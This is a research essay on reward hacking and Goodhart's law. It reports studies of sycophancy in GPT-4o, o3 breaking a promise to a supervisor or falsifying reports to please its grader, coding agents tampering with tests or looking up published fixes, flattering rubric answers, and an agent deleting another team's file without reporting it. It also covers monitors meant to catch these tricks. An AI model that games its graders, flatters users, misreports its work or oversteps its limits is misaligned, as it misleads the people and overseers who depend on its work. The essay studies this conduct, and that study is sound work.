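
### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the usual form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. This is too strong if taken literally, because next-word prediction has been a target for years, and models have become more useful as they got better at it.

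As a system searches harder for high scores, its success at the intended task will usually rise by less than the score indicates. Past some point, success may stop rising, or even fall, while the score continues to climb.

Random error is enough to make success lag behind the score. Suppose a grader's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus noise that has nothing to do with quality. If both follow a normal distribution, then on average

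gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above average is really only 2 points better, because luck accounts for the other half. But the higher-scoring answer is still always the better bet. A fall in quality therefore needs some other explanation, such as noise with more extreme values.

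A taxonomy published by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in 2018 includes several ways that maximizing an imperfect score can fail. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of the answers it trained on. A language model that maximizes this reward will write answers longer than any of those, where the rule may no longer hold. Longer answers may also have been better only because informative answers tend to be long, and padding an answer does not make it informative. A capable system might also manipulate its grader on purpose.

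### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed objectives that include only some of the things a person cares about. In their model, the person wants more of every attribute, but the attributes draw on the same limited resources. A machine increases the attributes in its objective as far as it can.

Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the feed's true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four numbers add up to no more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective, since well-being in particular is very hard to measure. Suppose these two start at 1 each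 and the other two at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. The machine might then take the feed through these stages:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Machine's objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first because the feed starts with too little revenue and engagement quality. But nothing in the objective makes the machine stop at 5.

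Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, such a decline is unavoidable whenever the designers leave out even one attribute. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm. For any level of value, however low, optimization will end up below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

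The theorem describes a machine that optimizes a fixed objective to the limit. It does not predict when the decline will begin or whether a real training run will get that far. It also assumes the machine is free to sacrifice the attributes the objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine can hold those attributes constant, a suitable objective turns every gain in score into a real gain. But it is difficult to hold a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant.

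### When a proxy can be hacked

Another way to ask whether a proxy is safe is to look for any pair of behaviours that it ranks wrongly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two possible behaviours, A and B, such that

proxy(A) > proxy(B) but true value(A) < true value(B)

The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. But a proxy can leave something out without being hackable. One that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen sometimes gives a better result the same score as a worse one, but it never scores the worse one higher.

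This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic on half of all days scores an average of 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any system that can choose any probabilities for its actions, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviours exactly as the true objective does and those that rank them all equal, which are useless for training. Considering only behaviours that score well on the proxy does not help, and neither does allowing only a little randomness.

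The result is more hopeful for a system that chooses from a finite list of behaviours, where Skalse and colleagues show that some useful simplified proxy is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their theorem, which is that the behaviours must not all lie on one line when each is described by how often it leads to each action in each situation. If they did, any proxy that distinguished between them would either keep the true order or reverse it.

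A proxy can be "hackable" even if no system ever hacks it. Language models choose words with probabilities, so almost every proxy for them is hackable by this definition, including those that have worked well. The definition covers trivial losses as well as disasters. It also counts cases where a low-scoring behaviour would have been better by the true objective, even if training would never have found that behaviour. For example, Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

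*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition of hacking, from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that tracks the true objective reasonably well for a starting system is hackable only if maximizing it produces a system that does worse on the true objective than the starting one. The paper proves that its method of repairing a reward with feedback prevents this. This definition is probably more useful for judging performance, since maximizing an imperfect proxy may still lead to a large improvement.

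### How far a reward model can be pushed

To find out when an imperfect grader starts to do harm, researchers need a measure of how hard a system has optimized against it. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the starting one:

KL = average of log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The average is over answers the new model writes. KL is 0 if the two models are identical. If the new model always gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in a thousand, KL is the natural log of 1,000, or 6.9.

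Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes with this distance. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on most of these labels. In one experiment, called best-of-n, a language model wrote n answers and a small reward model picked the one it scored highest. The large reward model then scored that answer. KL here is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking from 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9.

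If d is the square root of KL, the true quality followed the curve

quality gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a reflects how fast quality rises at first, and b how soon the grader's flaws begin to outweigh the gains. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5, where the gain is 2.5. The gain is gone at d = 10, and beyond that the system is worse than when it started.

These round numbers illustrate the shape of the curve. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers to each question. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after trying up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. With a worse grader, quality can peak after far fewer answers. If b is 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, after about 150 answers, and the gain there is only 1.

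The highest point on the curve is a²/4b, so halving b doubles the best possible gain. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The quality of the reward model therefore limited performance in this experiment. A language model with 6 billion weights started out better than one with 1.2 billion but gained less, and both peaked at about the same distance.

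With reinforcement learning, the curve was d × (a − b × log d), which falls more gradually. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers in that study. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

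A newer study examined how the limit depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and K is the KL that the developers allow. Allowing more KL helps only until K is about as large as log M. More data helps slowly, because of the logarithm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the achievable gain by only 41%.

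Aouad and colleagues tested this by training graders with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on up to 300,000 comparisons from a reward model with 70 billion weights. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The fit is a little surprising, because the theory assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, while real reward models are useful because they generalize between answers.

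In all these experiments, a model took the place of people. The curves therefore reflect mistakes in learning from people's choices, but not any difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They also warn that the pattern may not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate their graders.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI encountered the difference between what people choose and what they want. On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

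OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT updates with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

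The tests before release mostly looked good. The few users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy. It also had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI trusted the positive user trial over the testers' impressions, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

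OpenAI's user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A preference for agreeable answers could therefore raise both the reward in training and the trial result. The expert testers judged the model differently, so their doubts deserved more weight than so few testers would normally get.

By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to withdraw the whole update, not just the new reward signal, and restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to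 let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements, so its accounts do not establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. According to those accounts, OpenAI had written down what it wanted but still trained and tested the model on scores that did not measure this.

### Learning what the grader wants

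A model can become sycophantic without any notion of a grader, because agreeable answers earned more reward. It could also learn to predict what its grader will reward and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend.

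Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believes about them. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. If the two copies then use different quotation marks, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

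They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented EU law, behaviour changed much less over the run, so the later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular.

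In a more serious test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then had to choose between keeping its word and completing the task. The documents described a conflict between a grader that rewards completion and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
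|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. But Højmark and colleagues had implanted the beliefs, so the results do not show how often o3 would break a promise in ordinary use.

They also checked the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please. However, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because its training had been less effective. The method also distinguished ordinary models from ones that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Training to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b,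 and from 2 to 15 points in another open model, Kimi K2.5.

More varied training may not fix reward-seeking. Varied training helped the CoinRun agent because running right no longer always earned the reward once the coin moved. But satisfying the grader always earns the reward, because the grader gives it. A reward-seeking model can also repeat a grader's mistakes even when it recognizes them. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked for an odd number, but the model chose to satisfy the grader after seeing a note revealing that the grader rewarded even ones.

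### Whether to stop, simplify, ask or renew

Maier and colleagues argue that developers should limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI systems. They rely on recent mathematical work about the error in a proxy score, which is the score minus the true value. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme successes, most of the top-scoring systems are good, and optimization remains useful. If extreme errors are more common, most of the top-scoring systems are overrated, and more optimization can be useless or harmful. Nobody can calculate in advance which case applies, because nobody can write down the true goal. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent.

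This approach accepts that performance has a ceiling and deliberately stays below it. The caution makes sense if the harm is irreversible, and Maier and colleagues mainly worry about people losing control of AI. It is less convincing for ordinary performance, because developers who cannot predict the peak can still look for it by checking quality along the way with something other than the score. OpenAI noticed its mistake within days. The mathematical results also cover only certain kinds of distribution. Maier and colleagues think it plausible, but do not prove, that general-purpose AI is among the harmful cases.

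The economist Daron Acemoglu blames the choice of scores more than the amount of optimization. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) argues that training for user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark results produces "distorted intelligence". One example is that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing their assigned goals. Acemoglu also suspects that retraining a whole model for each new skill distorts its other abilities, but says nobody can be sure. He proposes using simpler metrics that are harder to game, and confining models to clearly defined domains such as legal work. This would limit how general a system can be, but not how well it can do a narrow job.

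Simpler metrics seem unlikely to help much. The points in CoastRunners were about as simple as a metric can be, and a simpler metric will often leave out more of what people value. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task is always hackable when judged by people's broader values. Confining a model is more promising because it removes some of the harmful ways to score well. For example, an agent without internet access cannot complete its task by breaking into another company's systems.

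Russell argues that a machine should treat its objective as unknown and learn about it from what people say and do, rather than being given a fixed one. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −10. If it acts on the more likely objective, it carries out the plan, and the average result is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. If it asks first and the owner rejects the plan when it is bad, the average is 0.8. Russell cites proofs that, under certain assumptions, such a machine does people no harm on average and has no incentive to stop them from switching it off.

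This approach sets no fixed limit on performance, which can improve as the machine learns more about what people want. But it still depends on a kind of specification. The machine's initial beliefs must include the true objective as a possibility, and its way of interpreting human behaviour must allow for mistakes. Otherwise it might conclude that someone who lost a game of chess had wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, and a machine could make its task easier by changing them. In 2022, Russell wrote that researchers would have to rebuild each area of AI to allow for uncertain objectives.

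Developers can also stop early, train a new grader and continue. In the reinforcement-learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Stopping early doesn't raise the ceiling on true quality under the current grader, but developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and train a new grader on them, which may raise it. On the reinforcement-learning curve with a = 1 and b = 0.3, a single run to d = 10 gains 10 × (1 − 0.3 × log 10) = 3.09, which is about the most it can gain. Four runs of 2.5, each with a new grader, gain 1.81 apiece, or 7.25 in total.

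Gao and colleagues derived this benefit from their formula but did not test it. The derivation assumes that every new grader is as good as the last, and it must fail at some point as the runs get shorter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer some theoretical support by proving that a person who keeps updating an incomplete objective can steadily improve results up to a point, if the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. In their example of recommended posts, a designer who watched all four attributes could stop the machine when each reached 5.

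New comparisons help only if the people who make them can recognize what went wrong. If OpenAI had retrained its grader on more ratings from people who enjoyed the flattery, it would probably have trained another sycophantic model.

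## Tests, answer keys and rubrics as graders

The reward signal that made GPT-4o flatter people came partly from users' impressions. Developers can rely less on impressions by having a program check the result, or by writing down in advance what a good answer must contain. But people still have to write the tests, answer key or criteria, and a model can learn during training to exploit any mistakes in them.

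### From a bug report to a reward

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the team turns old bug fixes into training tasks. Each task starts with a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) and the issue (the bug report) that prompted it. An automated pipeline splits the change into the repair and the tests that came with it, then restores the project to its state before the repair. The model receives the issue and the old code, and a script runs the tests on its answer to set the reward.

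The pipeline first checks that the tests fail before the original repair and pass after it. If they don't, an AI agent tries to fix the script. Tests that meet this condition can distinguish the broken program from one particular repair, but they may still reject a different repair that is just as good, or require something that nobody could guess from the issue.

The Qwen team found many such tasks. Some issues were only a few words long or referred to a private chat that the model could not read. Some tests checked something unrelated to the issue, and others passed only if the program's output contained a typo.

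The team judges graders by three criteria. Scalability is whether it is practical to grade as many attempts as training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intention the grade reflects. Robustness is whether the grade stays faithful for unusual answers and when a model is trained to raise it. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges are scalable and can consider more, but a model in training can learn to fool them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but slow. An expert who spends ten minutes on each attempt would need more than three years of full-time work to grade a training run with eight attempts at each of 5,000 tasks.

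### Removing bad tasks

To find tasks with unreliable tests, the Qwen team built an AI agent that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. It then judges whether the issue is clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what the issue requires. The team compared its verdicts with human ones using the F1 score, which reaches 100 only if the agent makes no mistakes. A version that could also see the original repair scored 91 on clarity and 81 on the match between issue and tests. The match is harder to judge because the agent has to work out from the code which solutions would pass the tests.

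Tasks that the model never solved included a much larger share of bad ones than tasks it usually solved. A developer might otherwise have treated the unsolved tasks as the hardest and most valuable. Most of them probably taught the model nothing, because every attempt failed, but they still used computation.

Training on the filtered tasks instead of unfiltered ones improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, and gave similar results on SWE-bench Verified. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is hard to interpret because OpenAI found that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

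*The Verification Horizon* also reports an experiment in which doubling the training data helped slightly more than filtering it. The task was to write a whole project from a description, and an AI evaluator rated the example solutions. The model scored 11.4 before this training, 21.6 after training on 9,139 randomly chosen examples, and 23.5 after training on the same number of highly rated ones. Training on all 19,050 examples, good and bad, raised the score to 24.8, although that run also lasted longer.

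### Right answers reached the wrong way

Tests check only the finished code, so an agent might pass by looking up the repair that the project's programmers later published, or by interfering with the tests. The Qwen team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where a task did not need it. Even so, the model retrieved a published solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those attempts passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. It tampered with the testing machinery in 8.3% of attempts, but only 41.5% of those passed. Tampering could still have helped if the model resorted to it mainly when it was stuck.

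The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and reduces the reward for suspicious behaviour. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looks for new tricks and adds them to the monitor's list. These are the averages over three benchmarks for models trained with and without it:

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no trick detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
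| Passed with a trick detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who saw only the total would have chosen the model trained without the monitor.

The 20-point rise in clean solutions probably overstates the gain in ability. An attempt counts as hacked if the model looks up a solution, even one it could have found itself, so some of the rise may come from the model using skills it already had. The same monitor was also used for both training and measurement. Any trick it missed counts as a clean solution, and training against the monitor rewards the model for finding such tricks. Independent reviewers could check for missed tricks by reading a sample of the clean solutions.

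The unmonitored run still shows how a reward can mislead. Late in training, its clean solutions fell sharply while its pass rate stayed high, so the tricks seem to have replaced ordinary solutions as well as producing additional passes.

### Graders for work that tests cannot check

A web page can run without errors and still look terrible. The Qwen team first graded web pages with a judge model that read the code and looked at screenshots. Models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised the judge's scores. The team's replacement grader opens the page in a browser, clicks buttons and fills in forms, and gives the judge a recording of what happened. Models trained with this grader did better on test tasks, and their code did not keep growing.

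Users can also act as graders. The Qwen team collected conversations between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at the company, and used another model to classify what each reply implied about the assistant's work. About 77% of replies were neutral, 20% negative and 3.5% positive, because satisfied engineers usually moved on to their next request. A model trained simply to imitate the conversations scored 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while training that pushed the model towards approved work and away from criticized work raised the score to 59.8%. These ratings are probably more reliable than those from ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because the engineers have to use the code afterwards.

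For whole projects, the team used an AI evaluator that writes and runs its own tests. Early versions often judged code without running it. Some repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests. After the team added instructions against these faults, the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. An even longer list of rules reduced this to 59.6%. GPT-4o had similar trouble with prompts that listed 19 requirements. A grader that follows instructions also has to be told what to do, and it can misunderstand or overlook some of what it is told.

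### Does every fixed grader wear out?

The Qwen team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow" (the policy is the model being trained). A grader can stop being useful because the model learns to exploit it, or because every attempt passes and the scores no longer distinguish between attempts. The team therefore wants developers to keep improving graders alongside models.

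This is too strong as a universal law. The team cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. But a grader can reject any program it cannot verify, so it does not have to decide every case. Formal proof checkers work roughly this way, and their rules can stay the same however capable the model becomes. A grader also does not become wrong when every attempt passes, since the same grading rule may work well on harder tasks.

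The monitor experiment doesn't test the claim either. The team compared a monitor whose list it kept updating with no monitor, so it can't tell whether the updates mattered without also training a model with the original list frozen. The judge that rewarded long web code is better evidence, because it was a fixed grader that lost its value during training. Quality also peaked and then fell in OpenAI's experiments with reward models, but it didn't peak noticeably sooner for the larger language model than for the smaller one, which suggests that the fall came from optimizing harder rather than from greater capability.

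The claim is more convincing as practical advice about graders that only approximate the intended goal. Developers of coding agents should expect to revise their tests and judges, because a model makes far more attempts than any reviewer can anticipate.

### Rubrics and the answers they favour

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain needs a good answer, but no program can test whether an answer is good. For such questions, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A judge model decides which criteria the answer meets, and in the simplest version

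reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling someone to call an ambulance, and 2 points each for five less important things, such as listing possible causes. An answer that covers all five but omits the ambulance earns 10 of 15 points, or 67%, while one that mentions only the ambulance earns 33%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that a model can learn to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One alternative is to group criteria so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

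Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, broke rubric scores into aspects of quality and found that some aspects got worse as the total score rose. The models favoured the aspects that the rubric covered most heavily. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", which a judge gives to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies it or because it is incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to answer medical and science questions. During training, the judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models not used in training then judged the same answers against the same rubrics.

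Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria, according to the panel's majority verdict. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that all three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria that the model being trained had newly earned credit for. That share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. As in the experiment with long sums, the grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the harm it did during training.

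The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required claim without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the specific point.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable it would find those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, at roughly the time the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. Developers can use this sign to decide when to stop training, but not to find faults in the rubric, because it measures only how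 well the model has learned the rubric.

The stronger judge did not solve that problem. When the panel of three models used the medical rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. When it judged overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

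The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but they can't list every way it might mislead. Training on such a rubric encourages a model to keep adding sentences, and the model's answers became longer and contained more false claims.

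All the judges were language models, so human doctors might have preferred the longer answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes checking only whether the gap between two judges grows during training, because a constant bias in either judge cannot make it grow. But a dislike of long answers has more effect as answers get longer, so this check would not rule out that bias. The fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste. Mahmoud and colleagues had enough computing power for only one training run in each setting, and they did not test whether adding criteria for things to avoid would have prevented the decline.

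Even a rough rubric can be useful. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to grade unfinished attempts at software tasks. The rubrics ranked two attempts in the same order as the final tests only about 60% to 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Yet a model trained on the rubric scores solved 51.6% of unseen tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete attempts and tests, and it needed about half as much text. This fits the theory that a model can learn from any grader with a positive J. The tests were still needed, because Yao and colleagues had used earlier test results to write and weight the rubrics.

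### What a zero for "I don't know" teaches

A grader can encourage bad behaviour even if every answer in its key is correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common scoring rules teach models to bluff. If a model has probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs c points, a guess earns on average

p − c × (1 − p)

At 20% confidence, a guess earns 0.2 points on average when wrong answers aren't penalized, and loses 0.6 when the grader deducts one point for each wrong answer. Saying "I don't know" earns 0 under both rules. So a model would score higher by guessing under the first rule and by declining to answer under the second.

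Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right, and scores 76. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, the guesser's score falls to 52. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. These included SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. On SWE-bench, an agent that reports that it could not fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken patch and reports the bug as fixed.

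"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question should state how confident a model must be before it answers. For a threshold t, a correct answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and an error would lose t / (1 − t) points, which is 1 point at 50% and 9 points at 90%. A guess then breaks even exactly when the model's confidence equals t. The threshold needs to be stated because the same question could come up in a pub quiz, where guessing is welcome, or in a hospital, where it may be dangerous, and the question alone doesn't show which standard applies.

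This argument better explains why false statements persist than where they come from. A model can't infer a stranger's birthday from other text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline to answer, but a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers discourages that.

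The paper does not test whether different scoring would produce more honest models. This is plausible because models respond to much subtler incentives, but a model must also be able to estimate its own confidence. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

### Mistakes in the exam

If 10% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect system scores 90%. Systems that are really 95% and 99% accurate score about 85.5% and 89.1%, so the difference between them shrinks slightly. A system that scores 94% must have given the key's wrong answer on at least 4% of the questions. A score above 90% is therefore evidence of something other than ability, such as having seen the answers.

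OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one case, the tests called a new function by a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests covered three.

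These flaws affected about 82 of the 500 problems. If all of them were impossible and the rest were sound, a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most 83.6%, and the best reported score was 80.9%. But models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points on the full benchmark. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a detail from the project's later release notes, and the tests required that detail. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory.

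OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after its audit found widespread faults there too. Some tasks were too easy because weak tests let incomplete repairs pass. Engineers thought this was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to how the tasks originated. Programmers write issues and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, and a test written to check one repair may not suit another. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models.

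Answer keys written by experts also contain errors. In 2025, the research laboratory FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers commissioned their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

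The way people build hard exams helps explain such high rates. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that the leading models of the time had failed, and models usually fail a question when its answer key is wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have wrong answers in the key, and models can solve 80% of the other 95. The filter keeps the 5 bad questions and only 19 good ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to 21%. The same effect probably explains why the Qwen team found so many bad tasks among those its model never solved.

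### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In METR's study, maintainers would have merged far fewer AI-written patches than passed the tests. To check whether maintainers were just being fussy about style, METR also counted a patch as successful if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The scores were still about half of what the tests suggested. Some rejected patches were merely untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the bug. The reviewers did not know which patches came from AI, and METR told reviewers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

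The reasons for rejection also changed between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely increased. But many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them, and maintainers rejected them only for poor code quality. The test score therefore rose a lot, even though these patches were only closer to meeting the maintainers' standard.

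METR found little sign that the tests were too strict. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject some correct solution, whereas METR checked whether the tests had rejected a good one. Older models often write incorrect patches, which should fail even when the test is badly designed. OpenAI also chose problems that a stronger model had trouble with, where flawed tests are more common.

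### How often models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

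Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures for the Claude and Grok models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
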